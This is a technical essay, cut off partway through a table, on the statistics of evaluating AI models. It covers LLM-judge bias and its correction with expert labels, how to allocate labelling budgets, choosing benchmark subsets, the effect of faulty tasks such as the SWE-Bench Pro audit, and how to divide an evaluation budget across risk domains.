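| 2 | 625 |
| 3 | 278 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 |

An evaluator who can afford 300 expert labels should prefer them to any number of raw scores from a judge with a 3-point bias. If the bias is only 1 point, matching the judge's accuracy would take 2,500 expert labels, so the judge's cheap scores are usually the better choice.

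Measuring a judge's bias requires expert labels. If the judge and the experts disagree on 10% of answers, an estimate of the bias from 100 labels has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a 3-point bias from none.

### How mistakes turn into bias

A scorer can pass a bad answer or fail a good one. Let $f$ be the share of bad answers that it passes, $g$ the share of good answers that it fails, and $\theta$ the model's true success rate. The bias is then

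$$f(1-\theta)-g\theta.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. This judge passes 60% of answers from a model that succeeds 50% of the time, and 84% from a model that succeeds 90% of the time, so a 40-point gap looks like 24 points. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a true success rate of 75%. The judge overstates rates below that and understates rates above it.

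Safety tests are especially vulnerable to scoring errors because failures are rare. If 1% of responses are unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones, the measured unsafe rate will be about 4%, even if the judge catches every unsafe response.

A judge with the same $f$ and $g$ for every model narrows the gaps between models but keeps their order. But these rates can differ sharply between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Gemma 3's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but raw scores from the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better with Qwen's.

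A judge's errors can even completely reverse the ranking of models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider true-or-false questions graded against the judge's own answers. Suppose every model tested correctly answers all the questions that the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

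A judge that agrees closely with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on 95% of each model's answers, its score for each model may be up to 5 points too high or too low, so it could misorder two models that are almost 10 points apart. Reliably ranking two models that differ by two points would take more than 99% agreement on each, unless the evaluator knows more about the judge's mistakes.

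### Correcting a cheap scorer with expert labels

An evaluator can keep the cheap scores and use experts only to measure how wrong they are. The cheap scorer grades all $N$ answers, experts label a random $n$ of them, and the evaluator adds the average difference to the cheap average. With $G$ for the cheap score and $H$ for the expert label,

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{labelled}}(H_i-G_i).$$

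In the medical example, the first AI judge passes 65% of 2,000 answers. Suppose physicians then grade a random 200 of them. The judge passed 132 of these and the physicians pass 122, so the judge's pass rate on this sample was 5 percentage points too high. Subtracting 5 points from 65% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

If the judge and the physicians disagree on 10% of answers, this estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points. The physicians' 200 grades alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, and reaching 2.4 without the judge would take about 430 physician grades. The judge helps because its grades usually match the physicians', so the average difference between them varies less than the average grade.

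If the labelled answers are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. The correction moves the estimate towards the score the experts would have given, so if they are lenient, the estimate will be too. Some questions also have no single right label, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that variation among human labels is not necessarily noise to remove.

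Survey statisticians call this design two-phase sampling, which takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and then an expensive one on a random part of it. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) traces the current methods to survey work of the 1980s and 1990s that combined random samples with model predictions. In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues applied the idea to automatic measures of text quality and found that it made human labelling only about 10% more efficient. Machine learning researchers have usually called it prediction-powered inference since 2023.

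A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a weight chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. A weight of zero ignores the judge, so with enough labels the method should do no worse than using expert labels alone. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used language models to predict people's survey answers and found that the best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another.

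### How many answers should experts label?

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of answers to label. Let $V$ be the variance of the expert labels and $E$ the judge's mean squared error, which for pass-or-fail scores is simply how often it disagrees with the experts. If the judge scores $T$ answers and the experts label $n$ of them, the corrected estimate has variance

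$$\frac{V-E}{T}+\frac{E}{n}.$$

This has the form that the square-root rule requires, with cheap scores and expert labels as the two kinds of unit. Dividing the best $n$ by the best $T$ gives the share to label:

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{cheap}}}{c_{\text{expert}}}\cdot\frac{E}{V-E}}.$$

For example, suppose a model passes half its tasks, so $V=0.25$. The judge disagrees with the experts on 10% of answers, and a judge score costs 1 unit while an expert label costs 100. By the formula, experts should label about 8% of the answers the judge scores. With a budget of 20,000 units, the judge scores about 2,180 answers and experts label about 178 of them, for a standard error of 2.5 points. Spending the whole budget on 200 expert labels would give a standard error of 3.5 points, or about twice the variance.

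The table shows how the result depends on the judge's accuracy and price. The variance columns give the variance of the best combined design as a percentage of the variance from spending the whole budget on expert labels.

| Judge's disagreement with experts | Share to label, judge 100 times cheaper | Error variance | Share to label, judge 10 times cheaper | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
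| 2% | 3% | 14% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 29% | 16% | 53% |
| 10% | 8% | 50% | 26% | 77% |
| 15% | 12% | 70% | 39% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 88% | 63% | 107% |

Even at a tenth of the price, the worst of these judges isn't useful. The two AI judges priced for PaperBench differ in price about 13-fold, which is close to the right-hand columns.

Angelopoulos and colleagues advise labelling every answer once $E$ reaches $V\,c_{\text{expert}}/(c_{\text{expert}}+c_{\text{cheap}})$. But an evaluator who drops the judge altogether also saves its fee, so the judge stops being worthwhile earlier, at

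$$E=V\left(\frac{c_{\text{expert}}-c_{\text{cheap}}}{c_{\text{expert}}+c_{\text{cheap}}}\right)^2.$$

With $V=0.25$, the two thresholds are nearly the same, at 0.248 and 0.240, if the expert costs 100 times as much as the judge. If the expert costs only four times as much, the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.09.

The formula for the share assumes an unlimited supply of answers. A benchmark of 500 tasks can't provide the 2,180 answers in the example, so the judge should score all 500 and the rest of the budget should pay for about 195 expert labels. The standard error would then be 2.9 points.

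Agents complicate the choice further because each new score requires a new run. Suppose a run costs $5, a judge's score $0.50 and an expert label $50. Each judge-scored answer now costs $5.50, and experts should label 27% of the answers instead of the 8% in the original example. Using experts alone also costs more, at $55 per answer. Combining the judge with experts reduces the variance by 28%, compared with 50% in the original example.

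### Labelling more where the judge is unsure

A judge may be nearly perfect on short factual answers but unreliable on long proofs, so labelling both at the same rate wastes expert time on the short answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the chance of labelling an answer should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 100%. The evaluator then divides each difference between the expert's and the judge's scores by the chance of labelling that answer, which keeps the estimate unbiased even though hard answers are overrepresented in the labelled sample.

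Suppose the judge in the example is wrong on 2% of the answers in one half and 18% in the other, which still averages 10%. Experts should then label about 4% of the first half and 11% of the second. This lowers the error variance from 50% to 41% of the experts-only figure.

To test the method, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 matches from Chatbot Arena. Labelling by uncertainty reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget the expensive scorer alone would have needed. On only the matches where the judge was most or least certain, it needed about 50%.

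These savings came under favourable conditions. The "expert" was Gemini 1.5 Flash, queried ten times per match, and the cheap judge was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's choices on other matches. Two related language models probably agree more than a model and a person would. The team had also set the labelling rates using data from other pairs of models. When they first had to use 200 expensive labels to estimate the rates, the improvement was smaller.

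On a question-answering dataset with human labels, prioritising the answers the judge was uncertain about worked little better than labelling at random, because the judge's stated uncertainty varied little. That uncertainty also predicted the judge's real errors poorly. Selecting answers using those errors, as if they were known in advance, often worked much better, so the method could improve if judges' uncertainty predicted their errors more accurately.

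An evaluation that reports several domains separately can target its labels in a similar way. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that the number of labels for each question should be proportional to $\sqrt{wA/c}$, where $w$ is the question's importance, $c$ is the cost of a label and $A$ is the variance left after the best correction. This is Neyman allocation with the leftover variance in place of the full variance. In their two surveys, correcting the model's predictions without moving any labels reduced mean squared error by 3.6% and 1.5%. Also moving labels to the questions the model predicted badly raised the total reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%.

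### The limit for the strongest models

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such correction can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert labels. Even with unlimited free judge scores, $n$ expert labels can be worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case the judge can at best double the value of the labels, so reaching a given precision still takes at least half as many as before.

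A judge's agreement with experts becomes less informative as the model improves. When a model succeeds 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that is right about 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones does provide information. It makes each expert label worth up to 2.8 labels when the model succeeds half the time, but only 1.6 when the model succeeds 90% of the time.

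The theorem applies when scores are pass-or-fail, the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, the items to label are drawn uniformly at random, and the method is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but only for prediction-powered inference.

The limit applies most directly to new models. When an evaluator tests the strongest model available, every other model is likely to be a weaker judge, at least on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The limit is less of a problem where judging is easier. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum rises from two to four.

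Actual savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the effective number of expert labels more than doubled only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it less than doubled for every model. Dorner and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of prediction-powered evaluation and found that the effective number of labels rarely rose by more than 50% and never doubled.

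Later work has looked for larger savings by relaxing the theorem's assumptions. The Chatbot Arena result of Angelopoulos and colleagues is equivalent to multiplying the budget by 2.5. This is consistent with the theorem because they did not choose which items to label uniformly at random. Win rates also differ from exam scores because two well-matched models each win about half the time, and a judge can easily agree with the experts more often than that.

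In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias in exchange for lower variance. Their method estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the judge's rates within a plausible range calculated from the expert labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the unbiased methods. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence increased the reduction to about 30% at best. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. In theory, a wrong assumption about the judge eventually does more harm than good as the sample grows.

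Their analysis also shows that when failures are rare, a judge's false alarm rate matters more than its detection rate. If 5% of responses are failures, a one-percentage-point mistake in the assumed false alarm rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as the same mistake in the assumed detection rate. Safety evaluators should therefore have experts label plenty of safe responses, even though the unsafe ones seem more interesting.

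*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies leaderboards that collect votes continuously. With judge predictions, a leaderboard can collect human votes less often at the same precision, but the paper proves that it must still keep sampling them to produce reliable intervals.

### Correcting from known error rates

Prediction-powered inference needs expert labels on each model's own answers, so testing ten models takes ten sets of labels. An older method promises to reuse one set. If the evaluator knows the judge's rates of false passes and false fails, the formula for the bias can be solved for the true success rate:

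$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-f}{1-f-g},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge passes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the earlier judge, which passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones, a raw score of 60% becomes $(0.6-0.3)/0.6$, or 50%.

Lee and colleagues recommend this method because the labelled answers don't need to have the same success rate as the answers under test. An evaluator could label answers from an old model that was right 30% of the time and use the resulting error rates for a new model that is right 70% of the time, as long as $f$ and $g$ stay the same.

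The correction divides by $1-f-g$, which is small when the judge is poor, so errors in the other numbers are magnified. The result can then be less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the expert labels. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers and its scores are free. By Lee and colleagues' formula, it has to be right at least 85% of the time to be useful for a model that scores 50%, and at least 93% of the time for a model that scores 90%.

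None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

Reusing error rates across models is also risky. On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen 2.5 was 4.8 points, but the uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

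Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates on each model before sharing them, and making weaker claims if the rates differ or the judge is poor. This check spends some of the money that sharing would save, and it doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. On the mathematics questions, the judges' error rates looked similar for the two models, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap between them when they were only 0.3 points apart.

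### One set of labels for several models

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) also shares labels between models, but it tests whether sharing is safe. Experts first label some of a base model's answers. The evaluator uses these labels to fit a curve that predicts the expert's score from the judge's score and, optionally, the answer's length, then applies the curve to the judge's scores for the other models. For each of those models, the evaluator uses another 50 to 200 expert labels to check whether the average prediction error is close to zero. If it isn't, the evaluator fits a new curve for that model or declines to report a score.

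The main experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five configurations of Llama models, one of them instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 was the expert, and GPT-4.1 nano, which cost a sixteenth as much, was the judge. With expert labels for 5% of the answers, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Accuracy averaged 94% across all label shares and sample sizes, including tests with only 500 prompts.

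The raw judge already ordered 91% of the pairs correctly, so the correction added little to the ranking. But it cut the typical error in the scores from 8.3 points to about 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Intervals around the corrected scores contained the true value about 95% of the time, while those around the raw scores never did.

The fourteenfold saving matches a design in which only the base configuration receives expert labels. For each prompt, judging all five answers costs 5 units and GPT-5 labels for 5% of the base answers add an average of 0.8, for a total of 5.8 units, compared with 80 for labelling all five answers. Checking the other four configurations with 50 to 200 labels each would reduce the saving to between 12-fold and 9.5-fold. The saving is also measured against labelling every answer. For the same money, an evaluator could have bought GPT-5 labels for about 360 answers from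 each configuration and used no judge.

The check did detect the case designed to defeat the method, an unhelpful configuration whose converted scores were 31 points too high. The configuration was still correctly ranked last, but its score was unusable. In a separate programming test, GPT-4o mini graded its own answers, and the check found a 6.5-point bias in its favour. A judge from another developer may avoid this bias, but only labels on the new model's answers can confirm that.

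The older Rogan–Gladen correction is safer when the share of wins in the labelled data differs from the share in the test data. Landesberg and Narayan varied the labelled share between 30% and 70% while the test share stayed at about 51%. Their own method's estimates were off by up to 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. When the shares matched, their method was more precise, with intervals about a ninth as wide. An evaluator who can choose which answers to label should therefore draw them at random from the test data and keep the judge's full scores instead of reducing them to pass or fail.

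### Using several cheap scorers

An evaluator may have a choice of judges at different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to any number of judges with a method called MultiPPI. In one possible design, a chain, the cheapest judge scores a very large sample, a better judge scores part of it to correct the first, and experts label a smaller part to correct the second. MultiPPI uses each scorer's price and the correlations between their scores to find which chain or other combination gives the lowest variance for the budget.

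The best combination of judges depends on the budget. In three experiments, each starting with 250 expensive labels, Cowen-Breen and colleagues varied the budget for judges. When the budget was small, the best plan relied on the cheapest judge, because a large sample mattered more than accurate scores. As the budget grew, the plan added more expensive judges. MultiPPI had a lower error than any single judge or fixed combination at every budget.

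A more expensive judge was not always more useful. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were no more closely correlated with human votes than those of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so using Pro alone was never the best option. Using both was worthwhile at large budgets, because together they predicted the votes better than either alone.

Another experiment estimated the share of correct proofs in a set of mathematical proofs. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave verdicts after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its verdicts correlate more closely with the true labels, which reduced the variance of the corrected estimate. But it didn't generally make the judge less biased, so an evaluator who paid for more reasoning and skipped the expert labels would still have reported the wrong success rate.

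## Which tasks should be run, and how many can be dropped?

An evaluator who can't afford to run a whole benchmark can run some of its tasks. The closer the score on those tasks is to the full benchmark score, the less accuracy is lost. Matching the full score is useful only to the extent that the benchmark represents the ability or risk of interest.

Most of the evidence concerns how well subsets match their full benchmarks, because researchers can check this against published results. Task coverage is harder to check. HELM is one of the broadest test collections, yet *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that its only sentiment-analysis dataset consists of English film reviews. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, names missing coverage as the project's main limitation. An evaluator could drop redundant film reviews and spend the savings on product reviews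 or reviews in other languages.

### How to choose a small set of tasks

Examiners have long used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the same results. In the simplest version, a candidate of ability $\alpha$ passes a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\delta)}}.$$

A task's Fisher information measures how much its result narrows the estimate of a candidate's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Efficiency* explains that in this version it equals $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the candidate's probability of passing, so it is largest when the candidate has an even chance of passing.

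Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1, and the evaluator can choose between a task of difficulty 1 and a task of difficulty −2. The model passes the harder task half the time, which gives that task an information value of 0.25. It passes the easier one 95% of the time, which gives a value of only 0.045. Information adds up across tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. A hundred tasks like the harder one give a standard error of 0.2, and it would take about 550 tasks like the easier one to get the same standard error.

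$p(1-p)$ was the noise in a single run when the goal was to estimate an average score. Here it counts as information because the chance of passing changes fastest with ability when that chance is near 50%. The sum also assumes that only ability links a model's results on different tasks. *Enough is enough* notes that real benchmarks break this assumption, so each extra task adds less information than the formula predicts.

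Another approach is to find anchor tasks, each of which represents a group of similar tasks. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used the results of about 300 earlier models on MMLU to estimate what each question demands. They sorted the questions into 100 groups, kept the question nearest the centre of each group, and weighted it by the group's size. They combined the weighted score with predictions for the questions they had not run. With 100 questions instead of 14,000, the average error was about 2 points, and the error was similar for models newer than those used to build the set.

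Careful selection accounts for only part of this 140-fold reduction. For a model that scores 60%, 100 random questions give an average error of 3.9 points, and it would take about 380 random questions to bring that down to 2. Each selected question was therefore worth about four random ones. The rest of the reduction came from accepting a 2-point error.

Evaluators can also test in stages. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) introduces Flash-HELM, a version of HELM that starts with a small sample of questions. Testing stops if the model's rank is clearly too low to matter much. Otherwise the sample grows in steps, from 20 to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. On seven models not used in its design, Flash-HELM produced ranks close to those from the full benchmark with up to 200 times less computation. It saves the least computation on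 models near the top, which go through every stage and are usually the ones an evaluator most wants to test.

### Dropping questions and dropping subjects

The same study found that HELM's rankings barely changed when the questions were cut to a tenth, but depended heavily on the choice of its 16 scenarios, or areas of testing. Perlitz and colleagues resampled the scenarios and found that an equally reasonable set could easily have produced a different ranking and a different winner. They advise against saving money by dropping whole datasets.

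As a rough calculation, suppose a model's true scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the 16 scenarios are a random sample of those that matter. Even with unlimited questions, the overall average would have a standard error of 3.75 points. With HELM's 65,000 questions, the standard error is about 3.8 points. With 32 scenarios of 100 questions each, it would fall to 2.8 points, using a twentieth of the questions. New scenarios cost money to build, but some of the savings on questions can pay for them.

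### Why random subsets are hard to beat

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured the smallest gap between two models that a subset of a benchmark can reliably detect, meaning that it ranks the two correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU, the smallest detectable gap was 20 points for a random subset, 12.5 for the tinyBenchmarks method and 3 for the best method. With about 250 questions, every method could detect a gap of 2 points, and random sampling was competitive with the rest.

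A larger subset reduces random error but may not reduce errors built into the selection method. Anchor Points was the best method at ten questions and the worst at 1,000. When it divided MMLU-Pro into 1,000 groups, with one question representing each, nearly half the groups contained only that question. The largest 100 groups contained half the benchmark, so 100 questions had to represent that entire half.

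Small subsets are especially unreliable for ranking similar models. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models of the same size on MMLU-Pro and found that about half of the pairs could not be ranked reliably with 25 questions. A developer choosing between two versions of one model usually has to make this kind of comparison.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested subsets of 70 benchmarks. The table gives the average error in points for the 44 text benchmarks and the 10 agent benchmarks. The last column is for BestRand, the paper's own method.

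| Share of tasks run | Text, random | Agents, random | Agents, BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The errors are larger for agents mainly because agent benchmarks tend to be small. A fifth of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is only 18 tasks.

BestRand draws many random subsets of tasks and keeps the one on which five other models' scores best match their scores on a larger pool. This avoids unusually easy or hard subsets. On agent benchmarks, running 20% of the tasks chosen this way is about as accurate as running a random 25%. But the five models must first run four fifths of the benchmark, which costs as much as four full evaluations if all models cost the same to run. Saving 5% of an evaluation on each new model would recover that cost only after 80 models. The method makes more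 sense when the five models' results are already public or the models are very cheap to run.

### Why a subset can fail on a new model

Selection methods use results from past models to find tasks that predict the rest. If earlier models that solved an algebra problem also solved 100 others, that problem can represent all of them. A new model might solve it for a different reason, such as having seen it in training, and the prediction would then be wrong for all 100 others. Difficulty also changes, since a task that half of last year's models passed may be trivial for this year's. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that rapid progress could cause such errors and recommended updating the chosen questions regularly.

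Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) later confirmed the problem in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, which compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, most methods did worse than simply running a random sample and using regression to predict the other results. When the new models were stronger than the old ones, accuracy fell markedly, and few methods beat the plain average of a random sample. A method that Zhang and colleagues developed did so consistently, but its gains were modest.

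Careful selection can still work well for familiar models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) chose questions that predicted the overall score without duplicating one another. Their method, using results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, predicted scores more accurately than the older methods. It would suit a developer who tests dozens of versions of one model, but an auditor testing a new kind of model has less reason to trust its predictions.

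Ling and colleagues also trained selection methods on older models and tested them on newer ones. The average error was 2.0 points for random sampling, 2.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 8.2 for Anchor Points. This comparison puts the selection methods at a disadvantage, because they were usually trained on only five models, and Ling and colleagues found that they improve with more.

### Agents and tasks of middling difficulty

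The best-tested rule for agent benchmarks is to run only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. Franck Ndzomga proposed it in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, using the Fisher information argument. On seven benchmarks, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. On the six with cost data, it would save about $450 of the roughly $720 it costs to test a typical agent. For benchmarks in which agents train their own models, such as MLE-bench, Hugging Face found no general way to drop tasks.

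The rule's rankings stayed close to the full benchmark's, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.94 across benchmarks and test conditions and never fell below 0.87, where 1 means the same order. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation sometimes fell to 0.54, although on Terminal-Bench 2.0 they did as well as the rule on average. These results are consistent with the evidence in favour of random sampling, because random samples became competitive at 250 tasks and the agent subsets mostly contained between 15 and 95.

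Predicted absolute scores were much less reliable than predicted rankings. When Ndzomga tested agents in harnesses that had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection method for each benchmark still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. But the predicted scores explained only 65% of the variation in the true scores, compared with 90% under the easiest conditions. Ndzomga therefore recommends publishing only rankings from the reduced set of tasks.

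Dropping tasks from a benchmark can distort agents' scores while preserving their ranking, or it can distort both. In a made-up benchmark of 100 tasks that illustrates this, earlier agents almost always passed 30 tasks, almost never passed another 30, and had mixed results on the remaining 40.

| Agent | Easy tasks passed, of 30 | Middling, of 40 | Hard, of 30 | Full score | Score on middling tasks |
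|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58% | 70% |
| C | 30 | 28 | 15 | 73% | 70% |

The middling tasks correctly rank B above A but exaggerate the gap. They show no difference between B and C, although C can do half of the tasks that every earlier agent failed. Those tasks may matter most in a safety evaluation, because a dangerous new ability would probably appear there first.

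Running ten of the hard tasks, chosen at random, would almost certainly reveal the difference. An evaluator who also runs ten of the easy tasks can weight each group by its size and get an unbiased estimate of the full score. For C, this estimate takes 60 runs instead of 100 and has a standard error of about 4 points.

The rule also needs enough tasks of middling difficulty and enough past results. Only 4 of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, fell within the rule's difficulty range, and the rule ranked agents poorly there. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must complete the whole benchmark before the choice of tasks is reliable, and advises running the whole benchmark again after any large jump in agents' ability.

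### Faulty tasks don't average out

Suppose a share $d$ of tasks has a wrong answer key or an unfair test, and a model passes a share $v$ of the sound tasks and $w$ of the faulty ones. This measurement error makes its score too low by

$$d(v-w),$$

or too high if it passes the faulty tasks more often. Adding tasks with the same share of faults doesn't reduce this bias.

That share can be large. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, 731 public programming tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

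The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27% of the benchmark) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34%) to be. Some tests checked for details that were not in the instructions, while others let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

The true share could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks. Checking a random sample of the other 445 would give an estimate of how many broken tasks the filter missed. If all the tasks in a sample of 60 were sound, an auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken.

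The best model's pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, but a score of 80.3% means passing 587, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. In about 69 tasks, the main fault was tests that accepted incomplete work, so at least 36 of the broken tasks the model passed had a different main fault, such as an unstated requirement. The model may have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code or memorized the published solution.

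### Checking tasks or running more of them

Suppose 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, and a model passes 80% of the sound tasks but only 50% of the broken ones. Its score is 71%, which is 9 points too low. Removing the broken tasks eliminates this bias and raises the standard error only from 1.7 points to 1.8. Checking a random sample of 27 tasks and removing the broken ones would give about the same total error as using all 731 unchecked tasks. Checking 100 would roughly halve that error.

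OpenAI does not report what its audit cost. If each engineer's review took half an hour at $100 an hour, five reviews of one task would cost $250, and five reviews of all 286 flagged tasks would cost $71,500. In Ndzomga's data for a smaller software benchmark, the median cost per task is $3.26. At that rate, $71,500 would pay for 30 more passes through SWE-Bench Pro, but they would not reduce the 9-point bias.

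Checking 100 random tasks would cost $25,000, about as much as ten passes. Spread across ten models, that is about one extra pass per model.

Existing results can reduce the work of finding faulty tasks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, recommend looking for tasks on which success is weakly or negatively correlated with success on the rest of the benchmark. A task that strong models fail and weak models pass may have the wrong answer key, but it may also measure a different skill, so someone still has to read it.

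Repairing a broken task is usually better than removing it. If complicated tasks are more likely to be broken, removing the broken ones makes the benchmark easier and changes what it measures.

### Dividing a budget across risk domains

A safety evaluation may cover several risk domains, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud. If each domain has its own limit, and exceeding any one of them would delay a release, the evaluator needs a reliable answer in every domain. A sensible starting point is then to measure all domains with equal precision, which requires sample sizes proportional to the variance of scores in each domain, whatever the tasks cost. If the decision depends only on a weighted average, the square-root rule gives the most precise result for a given budget.

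The two plans can differ greatly. Suppose the domains have equal weight, the budget is $20,000, and cyber tasks are both the most expensive and the most variable.

| Domain | Cost per task | Standard deviation | Tasks, square-root rule | Standard error (points) | Tasks, equal precision | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $100 | 0.5 | 131 | 4.4 | 170 | 3.8 |
| Biology | $25 | 0.4 | 210 | 2.8 | 109 | 3.8 |
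| Fraud | $4 | 0.3 | 395 | 1.5 | 61 | 3.8 |
| Average of all three | | | | 1.8 | | 2.2 |

The square-root rule gives a more precise average but leaves the cyber result the least certain, which makes it a poor choice if the cyber result alone could stop a release. A pilot can improve on giving every domain equal precision by showing which domains score close to their limits. If a model scores 10% in a domain where the limit is 50%, a rough estimate is enough, and the money is better spent on domains where the score is closer to the limit.

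Neither plan helps with a domain that has no tasks. Suppose an evaluator tests four of five equally weighted domains, and the model gives unsafe responses in those four 1% of the time on average. The overall unsafe rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on the fifth. More tasks in the first four would barely narrow that range. A claim that the model is safe in every domain would have no evidence from the fifth.

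Gaps like this are likely where tasks are hard to write or score. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a score of 90% rarely means a model succeeds on 90% of the tasks a benchmark is named after, partly because builders choose tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check. Safety evaluators who do the same could end up with thousands of questions about chemistry facts and none that test whether a model can help someone through a long laboratory procedure.

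A few tasks in an untested domain can be worth more than many in a familiar one. If a model passes all 300 random tasks in a domain, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below about 1%. Replacing 60 of those tasks with tasks from an untested domain would raise that bound to 1.25%. If the model also passed all 60 new tasks, the bound for the new domain would fall from 100% to about 5%.

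## What should be done about failed, refused and unfinished runs?

Even a sound task produces no score if the software crashes during the run or the judge refuses to grade the answer. The evaluator then has to drop the run, score it as a failure or pay to repeat it. This choice can change a model's score by more than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### Whose failure is it?

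An evaluator with a missing result should first ask whether the same thing would have happened under the conditions that the target quantity describes. If so, the run has an outcome, usually failure. If not, the measurement is at fault, and the score the model would have received is unknown.

| Kind | Part of the model's performance when | Part of the measurement when |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed environment | The agent's own action caused the crash | The machine, network or harness failed |
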